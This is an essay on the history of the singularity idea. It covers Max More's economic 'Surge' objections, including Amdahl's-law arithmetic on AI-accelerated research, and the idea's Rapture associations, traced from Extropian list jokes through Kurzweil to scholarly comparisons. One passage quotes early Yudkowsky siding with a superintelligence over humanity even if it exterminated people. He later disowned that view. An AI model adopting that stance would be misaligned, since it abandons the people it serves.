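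More argued that "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind, not just faster, would need better ideas about what intelligence is. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to use it to make anyone smarter, and he saw no reason why AIs should do better. If AIs' only advantage is speed, people can make up for it by dividing a problem among many researchers.

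This is a good argument against an automatic jump, but a weaker one against a fast climb. Raising and training a scientist takes about twenty-five years, while a company with one AI scientist can make as many copies as its computers can run. The company can also test small changes on separate copies without risking the others and keep the best change, which nobody can do with a human brain.

More thought the number of AIs mattered. He expected millions of fast AIs working together to bring "impressively swift improvements", but not a sudden break. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

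In his reply, Vinge made a case for people more sceptical than More, because hardly any of them had taken part. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why machines had never reached the human level. The analyst blames "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a play on the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. Under this rule, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

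software effectiveness = c · log(hardware effectiveness)

Here c is a constant, and each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to what software can do. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in programs. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had no way to measure the "effectiveness" of software. But if something like it held, More's doubts about the step from human to superhuman would be well founded, because that step would get no easier as computers improved.

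### Experiments, money and cooperation

More found it even harder to believe that the world would change within weeks. He wrote that this view comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. A superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need plenty of money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace.

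He gave the example of computers, which businesses had used for decades, though productivity gains had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work. In 2002 he added that many internet companies had failed because their plans required major changes in customers' habits.

A simple formula shows how strong this kind of brake can be. Suppose that thinking makes up a share p of the work in some project, and that AI makes the thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

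1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project is one-quarter thinking, and AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the project still takes about seven and a half years. To go ten times faster, the project would have to be at least 90 percent thinking.

More's argument is weak where it assumes that everything besides thinking takes as long as before. A chemist who can calculate which of a thousand compounds will work can skip 999 tests. How far thought can replace experiment depends on the field. Mathematics needs no laboratory, but a trial to find out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes a long time however clever its designers are. More allowed for some of this, saying that advances needing only reasoning might be "less constrained" and that physical change could come faster if advanced robotics and nanotechnology were already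 in place.

More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He concluded that progress would speed up more than people were used to, but that its curve would get nowhere near vertical.

Vinge still expected a very fast transition. He gave More no new argument for it, but he had answered a similar point from another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford thought a small group of superhumans would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities, and Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

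More's case depends heavily on superintelligent machines needing factories that people own and run, which would force them to move at a human pace. Once the machines can build and run their own factories, the argument from cooperation becomes much weaker, and only the time needed for experiments and construction still slows them down. More may therefore have described the first years after superintelligence correctly without showing that the slowness would last.

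Vinge hoped More was right. He wrote that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

### More's three singularities

By 2002 More was using "singularity" more generously. When Kurzweil asked him to define it, he gave three meanings.

In one version of the idea, the singularity is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which people can't foresee what will happen. Max More noted that people could picture this horizon as a fixed date, sometimes put around 2035, or as one that moves. As change speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but the moving horizon still advances as time passes.

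He named another version after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, human-level AI leads immediately to superintelligent AI, which leaves people behind. In the happier variants, the machines raise people to their own level by copying human minds into computers.

The last meaning was More's own, the Surge, a historically brief transition from the human condition to a "posthuman" one in which people no longer age and can reshape their minds and bodies. In the Surge, nothing becomes infinite, and different people can be at different stages at the same time.

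More had offered the Surge in 1998 as an alternative to the singularity, but he later described it as a kind of singularity. He argued that the change would be an unprecedented break with the past and that people today would find its result largely incomprehensible.

This made it easy for Kurzweil to agree with him. Kurzweil wrote that his own laws implied "at least a 'surge' form of Singularity" in the first half of the century, since exponential growth never becomes infinite. They still disagreed about how certain the event was and how precisely anyone could date it. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 scientists would understand the human brain well enough to recreate its powers, and he called this forecast conservative. More said only that the posthuman singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

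More also denied that the singularity was inevitable. He thought it would take hard work, some wisdom and some luck, and that biological warfare or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. Kurzweil, by contrast, thought that stopping technological progress was "essentially impossible". He wrote that two world wars had not slowed the underlying trends at all, and that progress flows around legal and ethical obstacles as a river flows around stones.

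### Passive Singularitarians

More ended his definitions with a warning about religion that went well beyond his one remark on it in 1998. He wrote that people tend to attach themselves to beliefs that promise salvation, and that millions of Christians in the West are drawn to the idea of a Rapture. He feared that the singularity was "especially prone to being hijacked" by the same ideas.

Max More thought two beliefs made this more likely. One was that the singularity would happen at a specific point in time. The other, which worried him more, was that it would inevitably result from the work of others. Someone who held both beliefs might see the singularity as a form of salvation and stop taking any responsibility for the future. He called such people Passive Singularitarians. He thought even Vinge's phrase about throwing away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", came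 dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

His evidence came from people he knew of who hoped to live for centuries. A "distressing number" of them apparently did not exercise or eat healthily, because they firmly expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. This is an impression rather than a count, and plenty of people with no interest in the singularity don't exercise either. But the example shows the problem with waiting. Someone who was fifty in 2002 and accepted More's best guess would have to live to about ninety-eight to see the singularity. Even if they were certain it would come, they could not be sure of living that long, so their own beliefs gave them an unusually good reason to look after their health.

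For the same reason, a fixed date need not make people passive. A believer who expects the singularity in 2045 has a date to stay alive for and can plan around it. Passivity comes more directly from the belief that other people will take care of everything, which a person could hold without having any date in mind.

Vinge had noticed a similar danger in 1998. Yudkowsky had argued in his comment that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge was strongly inclined to agree, which made him cautious, because many of the most successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not the claims were true. He added that they sometimes are true, and that people should watch what happens and take part as constructively as they can.

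More's complaint could be applied to his own support for biostasis, his preferred name for cryonics, in which companies preserve people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A preserved person depends entirely on other people's work to be revived. More has called death "the greatest evil", and in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) he was partly upset with himself for not having pushed Vinge to arrange for biostasis.

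More objected to people who assumed that an escape from death would arrive by itself, not to the wish to escape it. Biostasis is a precaution for people who don't assume that, and they have to arrange and pay for it while they are alive. According to Prisco, More recommends it because the breakthroughs may not come in time for his generation.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil found More's point about hijacking perceptive but reversed it. He wrote that the human longing for salvation need not be irrational: "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity." In that case, religions had hijacked the singularity.

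Taken literally, this is very hard to believe. Natural selection can only favour traits that helped people's ancestors survive and have children at the time, so it can't give people a longing because of something that will happen thousands of years later. Kurzweil suggested no other way a future event could have shaped human wishes.

A milder version is more plausible. People have always wanted to escape illness and death, and for most of history only religion offered a way out. If technology could one day provide one, the wish would be reasonable, and people would just have directed it at the wrong thing. This would work as a reply to anyone who said the singularity must be foolish because it appeals to people who want to be saved, but not to More, who had the same wish. A reasonable wish can still make people careless about evidence or their health.

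Kurzweil said that he shared More's dislike of passivity, since technology could go badly wrong on the way to the singularity. Yet he also gave a date for the central breakthrough and said that nobody could stop the process, and More thought that these two beliefs encouraged passivity. Kurzweil's position is consistent if people cannot change whether the singularity comes but can change how well it goes. Readers who remember only the prediction and its date may overlook their ability to influence how it goes.

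### Two complaints, not one

More's economic complaint is about how fast the world will change. His religious complaint is about why people find the forecast attractive and how they behave once they believe it. Either could be right even if the other were wrong, but they are easy to confuse because he used the same word, "Surge", for his alternative to both.

If a superintelligence appeared next spring and rebuilt the world's industry in three weeks, More's economic argument would be completely wrong, but his worry about Passive Singularitarians would still hold. It would arguably be more serious, because anyone who had waited for the event would have missed the last chance to influence it.

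If AI spread through the economy over sixty years, much as electricity did, and everyone expected this, More would be right about the economics, but people could still be passive. A man of thirty who expects doctors to cure ageing gradually by 2080 can neglect his health as easily as one who expects a sudden cure in 2045.

Evidence that institutions are slow therefore does not show that believers in the singularity are religious, or vice versa. The two ideas are more loosely connected in practice, because a long, uneven Surge, in which some people become posthuman before others, has no single moment of deliverance to wait for. More may have liked the Surge partly for that reason, but he argued for it on economic grounds.

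### The Surge flattens

By 2012, More's account of the Surge had changed again. In 2002 he had stressed the passage to a posthuman condition, but he now stressed that rapid growth does not last. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him calling the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", because the idea seemed to assume that many different technologies would take off together at the same pace. He expected a surge that might slow down or trail off, or perhaps a series of surges.

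He also placed the Surge in a grid of ten scenarios. Its five rows ranged from a reversal of technological progress to a full singularity, with the Surge just below the singularity. Each row had a "Voluntarist" and an "Authoritarian" version, depending on whether change came through many independent choices or central direction, and on what kind of society resulted. Someone who cares mainly about freedom might prefer a slow voluntary future to a fast authoritarian one, but a forecast that gives only a date doesn't show which to expect.

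In June 2025, More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", the first part of a series. He argued again that economics, organisations, regulation and human psychology would slow the effects of AI, and that human-level AI would not turn into superintelligence immediately. In "The Non-Singular Singularity", published that August, he distinguished accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He asked whether people should expect an explosion once they have AI with the full range of human abilities, and whether they could keep accelerating change while avoiding the other two. In 1998 he had mostly asked what would happen, but this last question is about what people could choose, and it makes sense only if the singularity is not inevitable.

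A reader replied that technological change did not seem to be accelerating. By the reader's figures, American productivity rose 110 percent in the thirty-five years after 1950 and only 79 percent in the next thirty-five, a fall in annual growth from about 2.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Productivity rose 39 percent from 1990 to 2005 and 21 percent from 2005 to 2020.

These figures for 1950 to 2020 fit poorly with the expectation of smooth exponential growth, in which the economy rises ever more steeply, but they fit the 2012 version of the Surge rather well. The gains from computers that More pointed to in 1998 arrived late and then tailed off. The figures can't rule out a singularity, though, because many people who expect one expect it to break with earlier trends, as someone pointed out in answer to the reader.

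Max More has become more cautious about the near future. His friend Prisco, who used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistic, has become much more optimistic because of recent progress in AI. More doubted that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon. He also expected regulation and culture to keep the adoption of new technology on a slow S-shaped curve.

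Despite this caution, More did not want to slow AI down. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a January 2026 debate in which he stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help. In 2002 he had thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence, but by 2026 he was counting on AI to help achieve them.

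### Would the brakes hold in AI research?

AI research is a good place to test More's argument, because an intelligence explosion would begin there. AI companies use the AI they build, so they do not have to persuade thousands of other firms to reorganise first.

Even there, Amdahl's law shows why a large contribution from AI may not make the research as a whole much faster at first. Suppose that AI takes over half of all the work in a laboratory and does it instantly. If people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only twice as fast. The same formula should worry anyone who takes comfort from this:

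| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes at the end. A brake of this kind can hold for years and then give way quickly, so modest early effects are poor evidence that later ones will be modest.

More's reasons for expecting a Surge can also be put mathematically. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how long the feedback loop takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation needs experiments that take at least a month, there can be no singularity in the mathematical sense.

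That helps More less than it seems to, because growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes a month and its ability, measured on some scale, is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, ability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth month. That is too fast to call a Surge. For More to be right, the delays have to be long or the gains from each generation small.

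People who expect an intelligence explosion now often describe something slower than the version More attacked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which is far slower than a transformation within weeks. This could even count as a Surge by More's 2002 definition, which required only a historically brief transition with no infinite rate of change. It would still be surprising by his 1998 account, in which companies move slowly and results take a long time. The term "Surge" has become loose enough to share some of the problems of "singularity", the word it was meant to replace.

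More's 1998 objections were more specific, but the first assumption he attacked is difficult to test. He asked what would happen once AI reached the human level, as though it would do so on a particular day. If AI passes people at one kind of work years before another, there may be no single day to start counting from.

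## How did the word acquire its religious associations?

In 2002 Max More worried that ideas like the Rapture would take over the concept of the singularity. By then people had been calling the singularity the Rapture for at least six years. The first to do so were mostly transhumanists on the Extropians' email list, several of whom expected the singularity to happen.

### "In the blink of an eye"

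The phrase in Vinge's 1993 essay that made More uneasy, "Perhaps in the blink of an eye", resembles a Bible verse that believers in the Rapture often cite. In 1 Corinthians 15:52, Paul writes that the dead will rise and the living will be changed "in a moment, in the twinkling of an eye, at the last trump".

Nothing in the essay shows that Vinge meant to echo Paul. He cites no scripture, and "in the blink of an eye" is an everyday way of saying "very fast". The mood is also different, since Paul announces a victory over death, while Vinge counts human extinction among the possible outcomes and says he would rather view these "transcendental events" from a thousand years away than from twenty.

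But Vinge deliberately used religious language elsewhere. He ended the essay with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he called superhuman minds "Powers", which is also the name of a traditional rank of angel, and called the study of them "applied theology".

Vernor Vinge's earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) resembles the Rapture more than anything in his essay on the singularity does. In the novel, nearly everyone has vanished from Earth, and the few people who missed the event argue about where the others went. Christian popular fiction has the same set-up, so readers who knew both kinds of book could have noticed the likeness without a critic's help. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, described paperbacks for teenagers in which the heroes cross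 an America that the Rapture has emptied.

### Jokes on the Extropians' list

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, wrote to a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, told him that "human history ends in less than thirty years". This sounds like prophecy, but he got there by arithmetic:

1. The human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the computers of 1996 managed about 10¹².
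2. Computers double in power every eighteen months.
3. Once computers are as able as human researchers, they do the research themselves, so each doubling takes eighteen months of *their* time.

A 100,000-fold gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, to close, which leads to 2021. After that, growth is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's doomsday equation, and all the remaining doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky therefore put the singularity at about 2025, though he admitted in the same message that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood.

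He also wanted converts, and in a plan for publicising the singularity he wrote that the "sole goal" was for the idea to infect most of the human race as soon as possible. He wanted the campaign to avoid the word "Extropian" because the campaign was selling the singularity and not "the cult phenomenon". Damien Sullivan replied on 1 December that some people might find the strong version of the singularity more cultish than extropianism itself, and asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to it.

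At about the same time, Sandberg lost patience with "singularity-worship" on the list and with Extropians who saw the event as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought the claim of inevitability had no more real support than the same claim about the dictatorship of the proletariat. Another subscriber, Forste (1996), agreed in *Singularity-worship* and was distressed that discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list. His message of 2 December 1996 seems to contain the earliest securely dated joke of this kind.

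Yudkowsky replied the same evening and denied that he got his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He said they came from experience. He had found that he could never match the author Douglas Hofstadter, and that greater ability in one area makes progress there enormously faster. But he said he could understand why all this "looks like religious ecstasy to the rest of you".

His denial is believable as an account of where the belief came from, since the calculation in his letter does not draw on scripture. It is less convincing as an account of how he held the belief. He divided problems into those that people had to solve before the singularity and those they could leave to the Powers. He put the question of whether the Powers would be ethical in the second group, and his answer for the time being was "of course".

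Other insiders made the same joke. *Godling's Glossary*, a comic dictionary of Extropian terms, defined the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture", according to *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's Transhuman Page. Yudkowsky mentioned the glossary in his reply, so it existed by then, though that entry may have been added later. The glossary's author signed himself "David Victor de Transend". His initials make "dV/dT", and *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists "dV/dt" as a name for David Krieger, so he was probably an Extropian.

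Even Sandberg used religious language. Three days after the argument began, he ended a message with the words "Towards Ascension!" In the same message, he guessed that the singularity would make 95 percent of people passive, because the thought that one person could change the entire future would frighten them.

On this evidence, the word's religious associations came from insiders. Vinge had given the idea some religious colour, and transhumanists then explicitly compared it with the Rapture, some out of affection and others because their friends annoyed them.

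### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

By 1998 Yudkowsky was using the joke almost seriously. In his comment for Hanson's symposium, he divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, slower stage, the earliest minds greater than human begin to complicate history. In the second, which he called "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn", an AI rewrites itself repeatedly, possibly within a fraction of a second.

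He also warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". He said he would balance their interests where he could, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005" and described the year as a target date, not a prediction.

Yudkowsky's argument assumed that moral questions have true answers, and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them and acting on them. If it exterminated everyone, he reasoned, it would have reasons so good that its victims would agree if they were clever enough to follow them. Religious believers have often explained suffering similarly, by saying that God has reasons beyond human understanding. Unlike most of them, Yudkowsky considered that his premise might be false, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary.

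He kept writing this way for a few years. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he wrote in 2000, describes a Singularitarian as the "advocate, agent, defender, and friend" of the singularity.

He has since disowned this work. In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", he argued against his earlier belief that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. He has also asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

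Yudkowsky still expected machines to far surpass people, but he no longer trusted that they would be good unless somebody worked out how to make them so. The sceptics on the list had asked him for something like this in 1996. But his early pages, which valued the singularity above humanity, stayed online. Anyone who wanted to show that the singularity was a religion could quote them.

### David Brin's longer history

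The physicist and novelist David Brin also commented for the symposium, and he linked the singularity to a much older hope of reaching a higher state. For most of history, he wrote, people hoped to reach it through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some added a fourth route, knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism".

Brin's examples included Marxists and Freudians, who built grand models of society or the mind and expected general happiness to follow from applying them, and eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human animal. Enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter, and others in the 1970s and 1980s were as passionate about space colonies. In 1998 some people seemed to expect that encrypting every message on the internet would bring freedom. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary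 society and a belief in salvation outside it.

This history makes the religious comparison less distinctive. If engineers and revolutionaries have had the same hopes, a singularity enthusiast need not have borrowed anything from Christianity. The examples also had very different results. Nuclear power works, though it never became too cheap to meter, while eugenics led to forced sterilisation and worse. Nobody could have predicted these results from the mood of the believers.

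Brin nevertheless believed a singularity was highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He thought the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people would need a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom to survive. That is a reason to hope for a singularity, or to work for a good one, but it is not evidence that one is coming. Brin had just described clever people who put their faith in transcendental dreams, and he was doing the same.

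### Kurzweil and God

Kurzweil brought religious language to a much larger audience. He called his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the last, intelligence spreads through matter and energy until the universe "wakes up".

He used his growth curves to connect this with God. He argued that evolution produces ever more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that religious traditions describe God as having all of these without limit. Exponential growth, unlike a mathematical singularity, never becomes infinite, so in his view evolution moves towards God but never arrives.

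The technology writer George Gilder had called Kurzweil's views "a substitute vision" for people who have lost their religious faith. Kurzweil granted that there were at least apparent similarities, but wrote that being a Singularitarian was "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He said he had not gone looking for an alternative to religion. As an inventor, he had needed to know when components would be good enough and cheap enough for his planned products, so he began to model trends in technology, and he came to his views through that work.

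Elsewhere in the book, though, Kurzweil prints a conversation in which Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. He answers that "we need a new religion", because a main purpose of the old ones was to make sense of death when nobody could do anything about it. Asked whether this religion has a God, he says, "Not yet, but there will be."

Kurzweil's two answers are compatible, because his answer to Gilder is about how he reached his conclusions and his conversation with Gates is about what such conclusions could do for people. Someone might learn from a doctor that they will recover and find the same comfort in the news that others find in prayer. But Kurzweil has little reason to complain about readers who see a religion in the book, since he used the word himself.

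### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known version of the joke is in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in it calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". She is mocking people who left their bodies behind and copied their minds into machines, a process science-fiction writers call uploading.

MacLeod's character who jokes about "the Rapture for nerds" has a creed of her own. Shalizi explains in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* that her side runs a socialist utopia of thirty billion people on "the true knowledge", a philosophy of self-interest and might makes right. The plot also undercuts her joke, because the nerds really did get their Rapture, and they are conscious minds, not empty imitations. People who quote the line as MacLeod's verdict on the singularity usually leave this out.

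MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits him with the first use. But in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with readers, Stross, who knew MacLeod, recalled him saying he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. This is easy to believe, since the Extropians had been joking about the Rapture for two years before the novel came out. In 1999 Red Herring reported that Extropians jokingly referred to "the technorapture".

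As Kurzweil became famous, people began aiming the joke at him. In an article about Kurzweil hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Doctorow wrote that he still didn't know whether the singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system". He summarized it as the belief that those who live rightly in a just society will experience a moment of Rapture, when their flesh falls away and their souls ascend.

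By 2008 the phrase was common enough to sell books and magazines. The novelist Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks*, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity that included an essay on people's longing to escape death. The magazine's *Waiting for the Rapture* refers to "the creed of the singularitarians" and gives the nickname as "the rapture of the geeks". The New York Times credited the joke to MacLeod and included a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that people who predict utopia always predict it will come before they die.

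The joke also changed what people thought the singularity was. For Vinge, it was essentially the creation of minds greater than human. *Waiting for the Rapture* is mainly about uploading as a way to avoid death, and a New Zealand blog post, *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), explains the phrase as a lampoon of breathless enthusiasm for uploading. The comparison fits uploading best, because the believer leaves the body and goes to a better place, but it fits badly with a machine that improves itself and then kills everyone. Readers who first learned of the singularity through the joke would have thought of it mainly as a plan for living forever, and could easily have missed Good's argument.

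In 2012 Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel. Its hero is a Welsh potter who hates technology and has stayed on Earth with the last billion people, while everyone else has moved into a cloud of computers built from dismantled moons and planets. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books thought the title had the same dismissive sense as MacLeod's line.

Doctorow and Stross were gentler about the idea. Doctorow said the novel reflected "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. Stross thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow, and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Earlier in the discussion, Doctorow said the singularity was useless as a literal prediction and best understood as a metaphor for anxiety about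 the speed of technological change.

### Who minds the comparison?

The word's religious associations most hurt people who take the forecast seriously and are not religious. The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) calls "technological singularity" an important and useful term that had a clear meaning until it became "the Rapture of the Nerds". The term's meaning was never clear, but the complaint is understandable, because someone who wants to discuss whether machines will soon design better machines first has to explain that they are not expressing a religious belief.

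Some religious people welcome the connection. Latter-day Saints believe that people can become like God. In 2006, members of that faith founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for this. They see the singularity's religious associations as a point in its favour, so comparing it to the resurrection does not work as an objection to them.

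*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* places the association in a long history of hopes for transforming human life. Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, is not embarrassed by this ancestry. He argues that people expressed these hopes through religion and magic until the Enlightenment turned them towards science. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a discussion on the rationalist website LessWrong, a contributor mentions the architect Paolo Soleri's stranger view that God and the Rapture do not exist yet and that people have a responsibility to create them. The contributor thinks the singularity fits this kind of religion better than the usual kind.

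Christian critics make the comparison for different reasons from MacLeod's character. On 20 May 2011, the day before the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture, the lawyer and bioethics writer Wesley J. Smith asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". Smith (2011) wrote that both events come at a specific moment, that both rest on faith, and that their believers accept either religion or what he called the "quasi religion" of scientism.

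Smith's second parallel is weak. He took his definition of faith, "the evidence of things not seen", from the Letter to the Hebrews. But people can also have good evidence for things they haven't seen, as forecasters can for next week's weather.

Secular satirists use the word "Rapture" to make the singularity look silly by association. Smith had no reason to treat Christian hopes as silly, since he was writing partly for Christians and the same piece appeared in the religious magazine *First Things*. He called Camping's prediction "bad theology", meaning that it got Christian teaching wrong. In his question, he uses "materialist" as the insult, accusing the singularity of offering what religion offers but without God. A Christian who agrees with him has good reason to dislike the satirists' joke, because it works only if the Rapture is ridiculous.

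Hughes describes other Christians, with apocalyptic beliefs, who have gone further and included human enhancement in their scenarios for the End Times. They agree with the transhumanists that people may soon try to remake themselves with machines, and take this as a sign that the end is near.

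## How closely does the singularity resemble religious beliefs about the end times?

Scholars of religion disagree about how closely the singularity resembles religious beliefs about the end times, partly because they have read different technologists and compared them with different believers. Many of their comparisons appear in *Zygon*, a journal about religion and science. These comparisons are fuller than those of satirists, who need only one point of likeness to call the singularity a Rapture.

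### Apocalyptic AI

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, argues that the resemblance is very close. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean popular science books that promise eternal life in machines. His main texts are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

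Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, restate the comparison as four shared features:

1. Both groups of writers divide the world in two. The ancient writers set good against evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil set the mind against the body.
2. Both feel trapped in the world as it is. Ancient believers suffered under evil powers, and the technologists complain of brains that learn slowly and bodies that die.
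3. Both expect a glorious new world, which is either God's kingdom or a universe filled with computation.
4. Both expect people to enter it in a purified form. God gives the righteous angelic bodies, or people copy their minds into machines.

Most of these features are very general. A campaign to wipe out malaria also has a bad state of affairs, people who suffer from it and a better world to come. Some of Geraci's more detailed parallels are better evidence, because a writer is less likely to arrive at them by accident. Moravec expects robots to give people an easy life on Earth before machines replace biological life, much as Revelation has a thousand-year reign before the New Jerusalem. Moravec and Kurzweil both think powerful computers could "resurrect" the dead by simulating them accurately enough.

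Even within Geraci's group there are exceptions. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

Oliver Krüger, who studies religion at the University of Fribourg, thinks scholars should separate two movements. Transhumanists such as Max More want to improve human beings and take a practical interest in areas such as diets, drugs, prosthetics and cryonics. Technological posthumanists, among whom Krüger counts Moravec, Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler, expect AI to replace humanity while human minds live on inside computers. He says these four did not refer to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s.

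The distinction is not clean, since Kurzweil has also co-written books of health advice for people who want to live long enough to live forever. But it still limits what Geraci's evidence can support. He treats Apocalyptic AI as one branch of transhumanism, and all four of his main texts are by writers Krüger calls posthumanists. A parallel between Moravec and Revelation is therefore very weak evidence about More, who expected no sudden end to the present age.

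### Did one come from the other?

Geraci also writes that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He argues that writers who hold this belief mostly reject God but borrow the theme of salvation, which gives their books authority with readers who grew up around it.

He supports this with a contrast to Japan, where the indigenous religion, Shinto, holds that a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured things. When Japanese factories installed their early robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed a ritual and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, although he denies that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.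 Robots can therefore join a world that is already sacred, so people don't have to escape into a different one.

This suggests that religion had an influence, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Japanese engineers could also have drawn on a golden age from Buddhism. Hughes describes a Buddhist text in which the coming Buddha founds a kingdom without war or want, where people live to be 80,000 years old. If religious background explains why Americans wrote Apocalyptic AI, it is not obvious why this text had no similar effect in Japan.

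In an earlier chapter, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) finds the same hopes in Europe, India and China, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism. Like Brin's list of secular dreams, this suggests that roboticists need not have copied Christianity.

*The Death Wish of Humanity* (Vox, 2010) traces religious and scientific apocalypticism in the United States from 1859 to 2001. The kind of Protestantism that made the Rapture popular developed in the late nineteenth century, just as scientific writers were beginning to describe an apocalypse of their own. After the Second World War, both came to focus on nuclear war and environmental destruction. On this account, scientific apocalypticism in America seems to have developed alongside the religious kind rather than from it, though both may have older Christian roots.

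Geraci's case would be stronger with evidence that a particular religious author influenced a particular technologist, and Krüger offers such a link. Kurzweil's history of the universe starts with matter, life and mind and ends with intelligence everywhere. Krüger points out that these stages match those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought evolution was heading towards union with God at an "Omega Point". Kurzweil cites no source for his scheme, but Tipler used Teilhard's term openly.

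If Krüger is right, part of Kurzweil's book comes from Christian thought by way of Teilhard, a twentieth-century priest. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has no obvious counterpart in Teilhard or in 4 Ezra.

### Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil with modern Christians instead of ancient ones. He chose three American Protestants, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales may exceed 100 million books.

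Lindsey is by far the closest to Kurzweil. Jesus said that "this generation" would live to see the end. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and suggested that everything could happen within about forty years of that date. The Rapture would come first, followed by seven years of tribulation. Christ would then return to rule for a thousand years and, after a last rebellion, remake the universe down to its atoms.

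Writing in 2005, Kurzweil also predicted an event forty years ahead, the singularity. He expects intelligence to then fill one region of space, spread through the universe and perhaps create new universes. Cole-Turner concludes that both men expect the transformation within a generation, divide it into stages and believe that people can know the stages in advance.

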